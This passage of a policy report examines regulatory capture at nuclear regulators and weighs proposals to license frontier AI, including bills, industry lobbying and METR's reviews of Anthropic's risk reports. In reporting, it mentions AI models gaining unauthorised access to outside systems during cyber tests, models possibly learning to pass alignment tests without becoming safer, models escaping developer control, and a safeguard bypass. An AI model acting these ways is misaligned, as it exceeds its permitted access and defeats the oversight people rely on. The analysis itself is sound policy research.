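The Atomic Energy Commission had an even broader double mandate. A 1954 law allowed private companies to own reactors and required the commission both to encourage the new industry and to protect the public from it. The government was creating the industry it regulated, and the commission's leaders saw nuclear power as their achievement.

This affected what the commission told the public. In the mid-1960s its experts updated an estimate of the damage a worst-case reactor accident could do. The results were alarming, and the commission did not publish them until 1973, when it faced the threat of a lawsuit. At hearings that began in 1972, some of the scientists it funded said they doubted that the emergency cooling systems in new reactors would work as predicted. The official who controlled research funding for these systems was also responsible for developing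 a new type of reactor, and he gave that work priority.

The manufacturers wanted quick licences and benefited from this, but they did not have to capture the commission, because Congress had already given it the same goal. Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture requires action by the industry, so much of the commission's bias did not meet it, though the bias harmed the public much as capture would have.

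Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1974. Its research and promotional work went to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy, and its licensing work went to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). This separated regulation from promotion more fully than the split in offshore drilling did, because the NRC had no reactors to develop and no leases to sell. But the NRC inherited the AEC's regulatory staff and many of its habits. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission concluded that some of the old promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC's work.

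### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, too lax or too strict

For most of its history, critics have accused the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) of being either too close to the nuclear industry or too hard on it. The best evidence that it is too close comes from Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. In late 2001 NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of the year, because similar reactors had developed cracks in a part of the vessel that holds the fuel. The owner objected, and the NRC let the plant run until mid-February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown.

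Davis-Besse nearly meets the full standard for capture in a single decision. An official investigation connected the draft order, the company's objection and the weaker outcome. However, NRC staff did not know about the hole and thought a few more weeks of operation posed little risk.

The opposite complaint is that the NRC made new reactors almost impossible to build. From the agency's founding until 2023, when a reactor at the Vogtle plant in Georgia began commercial service, no reactor first proposed to the NRC had done so. NuScale, which designs small reactors, has said it spent more than $500 million developing its first design and getting it certified. The NRC charges applicants by the hour and recovers nearly all of its budget from the industry, so applicants pay for long reviews and the agency does not.

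The lack of new reactors does not by itself show that the rules were too strict. Growth in demand for electricity slowed in the 1970s, interest rates rose, and utilities cancelled dozens of orders before Three Mile Island. From the late 1970s until 2007, no company applied to build a new power reactor, so the NRC had no applications to refuse. Its defenders can also cite NuScale, whose design the NRC certified in January 2023. That November, the utilities that had planned to build the first plant cancelled it because the expected price of its power had risen sharply. But the economic and regulatory explanations overlap, because strict rules and changes to them during construction had helped make nuclear power expensive.

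If the rules for new reactors were too strict, fear of blame is a better explanation than entry-barrier capture, because the main trade group for nuclear companies has lobbied for faster and cheaper licensing. Fear of blame also better explains the FDA's slowness over beta-blockers. Few people notice when a reactor is not built. The pressures are reversed for an old plant, because a shutdown immediately costs the owner money, while the danger is uncertain. An agency can therefore be too strict with newcomers and too lenient with existing plants without intending to favour established firms.

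### New deadlines and White House control

Congress has tried to make the Nuclear Regulatory Commission faster without making it promote nuclear power again. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 cut fees for developers of advanced reactors and told the agency to rewrite its mission statement to say that regulation should not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy. Supporters see this as a reminder that delay can also do harm, while opponents see it as the first step back towards having the agency both regulate and promote the industry.

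President Trump went much further. In February 2025 he ordered independent agencies, including the NRC, to submit their major rules to the White House for review. That May he ordered the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and to reconsider its assumption that any dose of radiation carries some risk. The same order set a goal of quadrupling American nuclear capacity by 2050. In June he dismissed Christopher Hanson, one of the five commissioners, without giving a cause, although Congress had given commissioners fixed terms to protect them from this kind of pressure.

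Some of the faster pace may be harmless. In December 2025, NRC staff finished their safety review of a reactor that TerraPower plans to build in Wyoming, well ahead of the original schedule. A review can finish early because it was better managed or because staff asked fewer questions, and we can't tell which from the date alone. Researchers could test near-deadline reactor approvals as they tested the FDA's, but there are so few reactors that meaningful results would take decades.

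Reactor developers stand to gain from these changes, and many had asked for quicker decisions. But the administration has its own reasons to want more electricity, so political interference explains the White House's control at least as well as capture does. On the day of the May order, Trump told the Department of Energy to create its own fast process for approving test reactors without an NRC licence. The department that promotes new reactors therefore also judges whether some of them are safe.

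## Proposals to license frontier AI and how AI firms have tried to shape them

An American company needs a licence to sell a drug or run a nuclear reactor, but not to release an AI model. Licensing AI became a prominent idea on May 16, 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified to a Senate judiciary subcommittee. He proposed a new agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence of a company that failed to meet safety standards. He added that the rules should not slow small start-ups or open-source projects. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, also backed an agency. Christina Montgomery of IBM, the third witness, wanted the government to regulate particular uses of AI instead.

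Congress has not passed a licensing law. Since 2023, OpenAI has changed its position, the White House has moved from opposing regulation to reviewing models before release, and legislators have drafted several competing bills.

### From a call for licences to voluntary reviews

At another Senate hearing, in May 2025, Altman said that making companies get government approval before releasing a model would be disastrous for American leadership in AI. The political mood had changed too. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says the federal government was so concerned about overregulation that it opposed states' attempts to regulate frontier AI. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

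Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the senators who had led the 2023 hearing, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* that September. Under the bill, the Department of Energy would test advanced AI systems, and a developer could not put one on the market until it met the bill's safety criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The bill is also meant to give Congress test data on which to base later rules. It has not become law. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that a year later the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on AI legislation.

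The White House began to change course in 2026 after Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, announced Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities. In early June, Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to submit new frontier models for a 30-day government review, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Participation is voluntary, and the order gives the government no power to block a model's release.

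In practice, companies may feel unable to refuse the voluntary reviews, because the government can hurt them in other ways. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a bill that requires approval before release as "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach". But a company would not break the law by releasing a model without a voluntary review, and a later president could abandon the reviews.

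Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Trump still opposed regulation in mid-September. On September 29, he and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.) Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Because the accord is voluntary, it gives neither the government nor the company-hired auditors legal power to stop a release, and it does not change state law.

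### Three bills before Congress

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a 269-page discussion draft that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published in June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept such a provision, and Trahan said that Mythos's abilities had persuaded her to support the bill.

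Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July with Trahan as a cosponsor. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). At 10¹⁵ operations a second each, 100,000 chips would reach that total in about 12 days. The heaviest duties fell on the developers that spent the most on AI. These duties included independent audits, incident reports and plans for managing risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, reports that the deadline for reporting a serious incident was 72 hours, down from 15 days in the June draft.

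The July bill would still have overridden state laws on frontier AI. Its supporters wanted uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork", as one said in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. Trahan has since revised the bill so that stronger state laws would remain in force, and Obernolte has not formally signed on to the new version.

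Two more proposals appeared in full in early December. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, who first outlined it in November. All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The table describes them as of December 5, 2026.

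| Measure | Status | Who would judge the model | Could it block a release? | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June executive order | In force, with voluntary participation | Federal agencies | No legal veto | Unchanged |
| September accord | Signed, voluntary | Auditors hired by the companies | No | Unchanged |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Not law | The regulator, relying on independent evaluators | Yes, if the model is dangerous | Stronger state laws survive |
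| MONITOR Act | Introduced, not law | The regulator, relying on independent evaluators | Yes, and every advanced model would need approval | Stronger state laws survive |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft, not law | The regulator, with government evaluators inside the companies | Yes, if the model seems unacceptably dangerous | Stronger state laws survive |

MONITOR comes closest to the FDA's method, because a developer would have to wait for permission. FRONTIER contains no binding federal safety standards, so it gives the regulator a veto without defining in advance what a safe model is. Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three. It would set federal safety standards, make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people, and let the government limit how fast a company increases its models' capabilities. But most of its measures would take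 effect only after 18 months. The main exception, the Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency orders, would begin almost at once.

Who would pay is much less clear, and Hashim and colleagues describe no funding arrangement for any of the three proposals. If government employees test the models, as under SAFE, Congress could use tax revenue or charge the industry fees, as it does for drug review. If independent organisations test them, as under FRONTIER and MONITOR, developers might pay their own examiners. The July version of FRONTIER seems to have been written with this conflict of interest in mind, since it required the Government Accountability Office to report every year on whether auditors remained independent of the companies they audited.

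None of these bills is close to passing. None of the 11 bills covered in Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) had reached the House floor by mid-September. SAFE is the only one of the three current proposals with sponsors from both parties. Its sponsors want it to be "a floor – not a ceiling" for state law (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). None of the three proposals would replace state laws with a single national rule, as some AI companies had wanted.

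### What experts and news reports reveal about influence

There is no licensing body to study, so researchers have looked for industry influence on the debate itself. In early 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with policy experts from government, universities and civil society. They did not approach employees of companies that develop general-purpose AI. Each interviewee picked the most important from a list of ways industry might influence policy.

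Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews. It includes steering officials towards some risks and away from others, and arguing that regulation would let China win. Interviewees also worried that companies' voluntary safety policies would become the model for regulation. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence over academic research in 10 and information management in nine. One example of information management is OpenAI's decision to publish less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models.

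Most interviewees did not think that American AI policy had been captured. If capture did occur, the majority feared it would produce weak rules or none (weakening capture). Only three interviews touched on companies using policy to hold back competitors. One expert thought barriers to entry were irrelevant when a single training run could cost a billion dollars.

Interviews are a good way to learn about private meetings and informal pressure, which leave few public records, but they cannot show how common a practice is or whether it changed a policy. In 15 of them, someone considered agenda-setting important, but this does not show how often it worked. The interviews are also nearly three years old. One expert doubted that AI companies were trying to keep out competitors, since the companies had not yet managed to commercialise their products, but OpenAI and Anthropic have since built large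 businesses.

AI companies could use tests of dangerous abilities for the kind of agenda-setting that the interviewees described. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) criticised a proposed federal framework that relied on measurements nobody had yet agreed on. Under the framework, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have developed them later with the companies being measured. Those companies know most about their own models, so excluding them would probably produce worse tests, but they could also favour tests that their models would pass.

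*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 news articles to study capture during the final negotiations over the European Union's AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The researchers drew up a list of 27 "mechanisms" of capture, then marked each passage that matched one, finding 249 instances. The largest groups were attempts to shape public debate and the evasion or contentious interpretation of existing laws. The most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation.

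The study by Birhane and colleagues is more useful as a catalogue of tactics, and as evidence that the same few arguments recur across countries, than as a count of cases of capture. Its 249 instances are not 249 cases of capture as Carpenter and Moss define it. An executive who tells a reporter that a rule would slow innovation is trying to persuade, and may be right. Birhane and colleagues call their study mainly descriptive and say that it does not measure how much capture occurs. The number also depends on what journalists chose to cover, and three-quarters of the articles came from Reuters.

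### What companies tell regulators in writing

Public comments leave a better record. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, then compared types of commenter, adjusting for comment length.

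Tran and colleagues found that comments from universities, civil society groups and government bodies contained more than twice as many citations as comments from businesses. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. These findings are evidence against the idea that companies were overwhelming officials with technical material. Trade associations, which usually speak for companies, cited about 1.7 times as many sources as individual businesses and relied more on law and government documents. Companies may therefore leave the more formal arguments to their associations.

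The study is evidence against one form of information capture, in which industry swamps an agency with public comments. It measures what people submitted but not how officials used it. A company can influence a rule with a single unsourced claim about its own model, because nobody else can check it. In the earlier research that Tran and colleagues review, some studies found that businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules, while another found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. The study's sample also excludes proposals that led to no government response, and public comments don't include what companies say in private meetings.

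### Lobbying, election money and jobs

The number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington more than doubled between 2022 and 2023, and industry hired 85 percent of them, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each reported spending about $3 million on federal lobbying. Meta reported about $26 million, but its total covers every issue it lobbies on. These disclosures show how much a company lobbies and on which subjects, but usually not what it asked for, which matters because one AI company may lobby for a bill that another opposes. Wei and colleagues also note that many companies that publicly support regulation are much less supportive in private.

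Election spending shows the division clearly. Leading the Future, a group of political committees that opposes strict AI regulation, raised about $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards. The sums will probably grow. In an investigation summarised by Hashim and colleagues, Irwin expects AI money in the 2028 elections to far exceed what was spent in the 2026 midterms.

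The effect of this money on policy is hard to measure. Donors tend to support candidates who already agree with them, so a friendly vote after a donation is weak evidence of influence. Large totals can also overstate how much was spent to influence AI policy. Birhane and colleagues mention the $250 million that Elon Musk gave to groups supporting Trump before the 2024 election, but Musk also owned car and rocket businesses that depended on federal policy. A better test would compare how the same legislators voted before and after AI groups began spending in their districts.

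People also move in both directions between the industry and government. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, came from Scale AI, which supplies data for training models, and White House adviser Sriram Krishnan came from Andreessen Horowitz. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, which tested models under voluntary agreements, joined Anthropic in 2025. Interviewees told Wei and colleagues that a top aide to Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer had become a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was then the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum.

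That sequence is suggestive, but Microsoft was also one of the largest companies in the field and an obvious one to invite. AI officials have not yet made any licensing decisions, so researchers cannot test them for favouritism as they tested patent examiners. Some of Wei and colleagues' interviewees expected the problem to grow once rules existed, because companies would especially value the people who had written them.

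### Companies that want rules and companies that fight them

AI companies disagree about regulation. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of frontier models, arguing that such rules should be federal. Anthropic, which had won several changes, said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed the bill. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including some chief executives, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace automated AI development, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. Schiff (2026) wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that the biggest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation".

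Opponents of regulation have often explained AI firms' support for it as entry-barrier capture. In 2023 Marc Andreessen, a founder of Andreessen Horowitz, argued that large AI companies wanted the government to protect them as a cartel from start-ups and open-source competitors. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser and a venture capitalist, said Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

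The accusers had interests of their own. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI start-ups, and Meta was giving away models that a licensing rule might have restricted. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of accusations that serve the accuser, although such accusations can still be true. The July version of FRONTIER does little to support the charge, because it placed its heaviest duties on the biggest spenders.

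People who want strong regulation make the opposite accusation. It amounts to a charge of capture that weakens regulation, though they do not always use the word "capture". They see the campaigns to block state laws, and the money behind Leading the Future, as an attempt to escape oversight. Most of these accusations come from advocacy groups and researchers, not rival companies, but Anthropic made a milder version when it announced its donation to Public First Action, saying that vast resources had gone to groups opposed to AI safeguards.

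In October 2026 Anthropic itself faced this charge, after Politico published a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than FRONTIER and put the company's business interests ahead of safety. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court. The court would not defer to the department and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model might do to the developer, its users and the public.

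*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the draft bill would have let the government act only against a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Companies could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. The draft would also have overridden some state laws on frontier AI.

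The draft also had points in its favour. Hashim thought it improved on FRONTIER in its rules on company security and its treatment of automated AI research. A company that believes the executive branch has treated it unfairly also has a reason to want a court involved, and judges can protect developers from political interference as well as from justified regulation. Anthropic said the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

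The episode is good evidence that a company tried to shape the law, and some terms of the draft would have made a dangerous model harder to stop. The episode is not a case of capture, because Congress has not adopted the draft. The three proposals now under discussion differ from the draft on the points that drew the most criticism, since all of them would preserve stronger state laws and create a regulator with power to block dangerous models.

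## Whether the FDA and CDC record predicts capture of an AI licensing body

Opponents of a licence for frontier AI often treat the FDA's history as a warning. Their case has several steps, and a reader could accept some of them without the rest:

1. Regulated firms have bent FDA and CDC decisions against the public interest.
2. They succeeded because of how licensing works.
3. An agency that licensed AI models would have the same weaknesses.
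4. Companies would find the alternatives harder to capture, or would do less harm by capturing them.
5. Governments should therefore not license AI models.

*The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”*, a 2023 essay from the free-market R Street Institute, comes closest to making the whole argument. It argues that all agencies tend towards capture and that those devoted to one industry are most at risk, because officials and companies share an interest in avoiding disruption. It adds that established AI companies would help develop the first rules and would gain from raising their rivals' costs. *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, predicts that vetting models before release would lead to capture, politicised decisions and legal uncertainty.

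Two other critics focus on alternatives. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes competing private regulators instead of a central government one. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) would leave most problems to the courts and to laws that already apply to everyone.

Others draw different lessons from the FDA. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) takes no position on whether to create a new agency, but it praises the FDA's power to make companies produce evidence about their products. Carpenter and Ezell think simply copying the FDA would work poorly for frontier AI, though experience might remove some of the obstacles.

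### Whether firms bent decisions against the public

The FDA has faced many attempts at influence and made several decisions that look too generous to industry, but there is little proof that the influence caused the decisions. The approvals of eteplirsen and Aduhelm come closest to proving it, but patients' demands or officials' own convictions could explain both. At the CDC, opioid manufacturers' allies won only small changes to the 2016 prescribing guideline. The health secretary made the largest recent changes to vaccine policy, and they reduced manufacturers' sales.

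The suspect decisions were also mostly too lax, whereas R Street expects an AI agency to be too strict with newcomers. There is much less evidence that large drug companies captured the FDA to keep small ones out, since even a neutral regulator would tend to approve familiar firms sooner. Someone who fears another Aduhelm has a reason to want a stricter licence rather than no licence.

Even repeated leniency would not show that the public would be better off without the FDA. The AI Now Institute cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski's point that nobody knew much about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. A lenient FDA still makes companies run trials that they might otherwise skip. Carpenter and Moss would count this kind of leniency as one of the milder forms of capture.

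### Whether licensing was the cause

Most of the CDC's work involves no licence, yet companies have tried to influence it too. Makers of hepatitis C tests and drugs paid for work that promoted testing. The CDC also softened its safety advice to a meatpacking plant, although it had no power to enforce that advice. Patent examiners do not decide whether anyone may sell a product, but they granted more patents to firms that later hired them. AI companies already spend heavily on lobbying in the United States, which does not license their models.

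In each of these cases, a decision was worth a lot of money to a company, or an official had something to gain from pleasing one. Licensing probably attracts more effort to influence the outcome, because a single refusal can keep a product off the market. It also gives the agency more bargaining power. AI Now Institute finds that the FDA's power is greatest before a drug goes on sale and drops significantly afterwards. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to carry out further studies. An agency that could act only after a product's release would always be in that weaker position.

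R Street's point about a shared dislike of disruption applies to any agency that oversees a single industry, whether or not it issues licences. R Street would rather rely on existing agencies, and it names the FDA among those that can already remove unsafe products. It could reply that no agency could understand every use of AI the way the FDA understands medicine. That is a serious objection to a general AI regulator, but it concerns expertise rather than capture.

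Nobody has compared otherwise similar industries with and without licensing, so the second step of the argument is unproven. Such a comparison would be hard to interpret, because an industry may have avoided licensing by lobbying against it.

### How well frontier AI suits a licence

Carpenter and Ezell identify conditions that make approval regulation workable for drugs and ask whether frontier AI meets them, mainly to judge whether a licence would work at all. Where AI fails to meet a condition, companies also gain more room to influence the agency.

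The regulator has to be able to identify the product. A drug is a particular molecule, and the law defines when a molecule counts as new. Developers and their customers can change an AI model by training it further or embedding it in other software, and either change can make it more dangerous. Ball notes that developers update their models almost every week. Someone would have to decide which updates needed a fresh approval, and companies would have reason to press for as few as possible, which could lead to capture that weakens regulation. Having so many versions would also make it harder to combine reports of harm, which the FDA can do when thousands of patients take the same drug.

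A licence that applied only to release could miss much of the danger. A failed drug on a laboratory shelf threatens hardly anyone, but a company can use an unreleased AI model in its own business, and thieves could copy it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers an internal model as well as released ones. For the main kinds of misalignment it examines, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, the report judges catastrophic harm from customers' use unlikely compared with harm from use inside the company. A developer that wanted to appear well regulated could therefore support a release licence that did not cover its internal use.

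The risk also has to be measurable. Drug reviewers know to look for liver damage and can estimate its frequency from trials. Carpenter and Ezell write that perhaps the most important obstacle to licensing AI is the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. Some harms have no known probability, and testers may not have imagined others. Carpenter and Ezell compare this problem with the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

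*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) reports that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or only taught it to do well on the tests.

Without an agreed measure of whether an AI model is safe enough, officials would depend more on the developer's interpretation of its results, so information capture would be easier. It would also be harder to prove. Critics could judge the FDA's approval of eteplirsen by a legal test, and later trials might contradict the agency's finding that the drug met it, but AI safety has no comparable test. Fear of blame for a disaster could also make officials too cautious, even if no company had captured the licensing body.

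Finally, the government has to be able to enforce the rules. The largest training runs need so much computing power that officials could detect many of them through the companies that supply it. But cheaper methods may let smaller groups build dangerous models, and developers could move abroad or threaten to move to win leniency. The drug record is somewhat reassuring. European countries long had weaker standards than the United States, but Carpenter and Ezell point out that Europe moved towards the stricter American rules. However, many governments see AI as a strategic contest, and they do not see new medicines that way.

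Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of licensing AI. The FDA began with a 1906 law that let the government remove dangerous drugs from sale but not block them in advance, and its methods improved along with medical statistics. But they acknowledge that if the worst risks of AI are real, a serious early failure might leave no chance to learn from it.

### What an outside judge could see at Anthropic

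Carpenter and Ezell's remaining condition is that the regulator can observe the company's tests. A drug company needs the FDA's permission to begin human trials, and hospitals and outside scientists take part in them, so it is hard to hide that a trial took place. An AI company can test a model with its own staff on its own computers. Close supervision might require a large staff, as it does in banking, where American agencies employed more than 60,000 examiners in 2022.

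Reviews by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, show how much an outside reviewer depends on the developer. Anthropic's August report concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to redact their review or veto its publication.

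Anthropic used neither power, and METR did not change its conclusions in response to the company's comments. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

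METR soon had much better access. According to the journalist Kanehiro Akinai (2026), writing for a Japanese news site, Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had begun giving six METR staff almost the same access to internal systems as its own risk team has. Anthropic also gave up any veto over publication of METR's risk analysis.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, assessed the danger from AI that speeds up AI research, using a private version of the report and extensive other data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold.

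The wider access did not let the public check METR's reasoning. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which appeared the same day, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a legitimate concern, particularly if faster AI development is dangerous, but the same redactions could hide embarrassing facts. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Much of that material had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it would not have settled every question.

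Heavy redaction can be avoided. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in an earlier pilot, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

A developer may also miss something in its own records. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed a set of relevant records. Staff found those records, which contained a fourth incident, in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using an automatic scan to pick out 9.2 million for its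 own model, Claude, to review. It found no other incidents as serious. A regulator that accepted such a search would be relying partly on a developer's model to assess that developer's models.

None of this is evidence that Anthropic captured METR, which criticised the company's report and disagreed with part of it. METR is not a regulator and sees only what a company agrees to show. A licensing body could refuse approval until it received the original data, just as the FDA had experts reread the muscle images for eteplirsen. But it could not ask for a test that nobody had invented, and it might not know that some records existed. The risk of information capture would therefore be lower than in a voluntary review, but probably higher than at the FDA.

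### How AI companies differ from drug companies

AI companies also differ from drug companies in ways that affect how likely capture is and how much harm it would do. The table gives the probable effect of each difference on an AI agency, compared with the FDA.

| Difference from drugs | Weakening capture | Entry-barrier capture |
|---|---|---|
| A handful of leading developers | Raises the risk | Unclear, since high costs already limit entry |
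| A larger pay gap between industry and government | Probably raises the risk | Little effect |
| Much faster replacement of products | Raises the risk, though frequent reviews help the agency | Raises the risk |
| A government that wants the product for itself | Raises the risk | Raises the risk if officials favour existing suppliers |
| No doctors or health insurers as a second check | Raises the harm from a bad approval | Little effect |

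Carpenter and Ezell point out that a small number of companies is easier to supervise. But a few rich companies can also organise more easily than the public, whose losses are spread across many people. An official who annoys one of five possible employers loses more future options than one who annoys one of hundreds, and an agency would struggle to find expert advisers with no ties to any of the five. According to the AI Now Institute, an AI agency would also face a problem that the FDA does not, because testing AI models will probably require computing power from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, which sell AI products that the agency might have to judge.

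Competition between the companies reduces some of this risk. In the 1980s, the FDA's bribery scandal came to light because a rival drug maker hired detectives. In 2026, according to Londoño, another company warned about a way around the safeguards on Fable, one of Anthropic's models. Companies have good reason to expose a favour to a rival, but less reason to complain about leniency that benefits them all.

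The danger of an entry barrier depends largely on which companies the law covers. Building a frontier model already costs so much that a licence would add little difficulty for most newcomers. But Ball warns that a fixed technical threshold would cover more and more companies as AI develops, including small ones that could not afford to comply. If Congress never raised the threshold, a rule meant for a few large companies could end up protecting them from competition. Ball also notes that technology companies have seldom lobbied for regulatory barriers against competitors in recent decades, which makes R Street's prediction less likely but does not rule it out.

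Pay would be a bigger problem for an AI licensing body than for the FDA, because drug companies can offer about twice an FDA official's salary, while leading AI researchers can earn many times a government salary. In the earlier invented example, where the outside job was worth one and a half times the government one, the formula showed officials giving up 6 percent of their potential pay to avoid a lobbying ban. If the outside job were worth ten times the government one, the figure would be 40 percent. More officials would then make public decisions with a private career in mind, though they would not necessarily be lenient. Ball concedes that the British and American AI safety institutes have recruited able staff despite the pay, so the problem may be keeping them.

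AI models also become outdated quickly. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* contrasts the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months that many models last. This compares one product's development time with another's useful life. A fairer comparison is how much of each product's useful life a review would use up. Suppose a drug would sell for ten years before cheap copies appeared, and a model for one year before a better one replaced it. A 10-month review would use up about 8 percent of the drug's time and 83 percent of the model's. A 30-day review would use up about 8 percent of the model's time.

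Developers release new models quickly, so an AI agency would face intense pressure to set short deadlines. The FDA's record suggests that approvals made just before a deadline have more safety problems. Delay would also hurt a start-up with one product more than a large company with several. However, frequent releases would give the agency some power, because a developer that misled it would soon have to return with another model.

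The government's own interest in AI could make the agency more lenient. Public programmes also buy a lot of medicine, but they have a reason to resist poor or overpriced drugs, as Medicare did with Aduhelm. Military and intelligence agencies, by contrast, may want a powerful model as soon as possible, and Ball writes that in the competition with China "every month matters". Officials would then be under pressure both to promote the technology and to restrain it, as the Atomic Energy Commission was. Political interference might lead to a lax decision even if no company had asked for one.

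If the FDA wrongly approves a drug, a doctor can still decline to prescribe it and an insurer can refuse to pay for it. AI Now describes doctors and insurers as an important second line of defence and finds no equivalent for AI. A bank that buys an AI system to assess loan applications may check that it works, but has less reason to protect the applicants. One customer's caution also does little to protect the public if another customer uses the same model to write code for a cyberattack.

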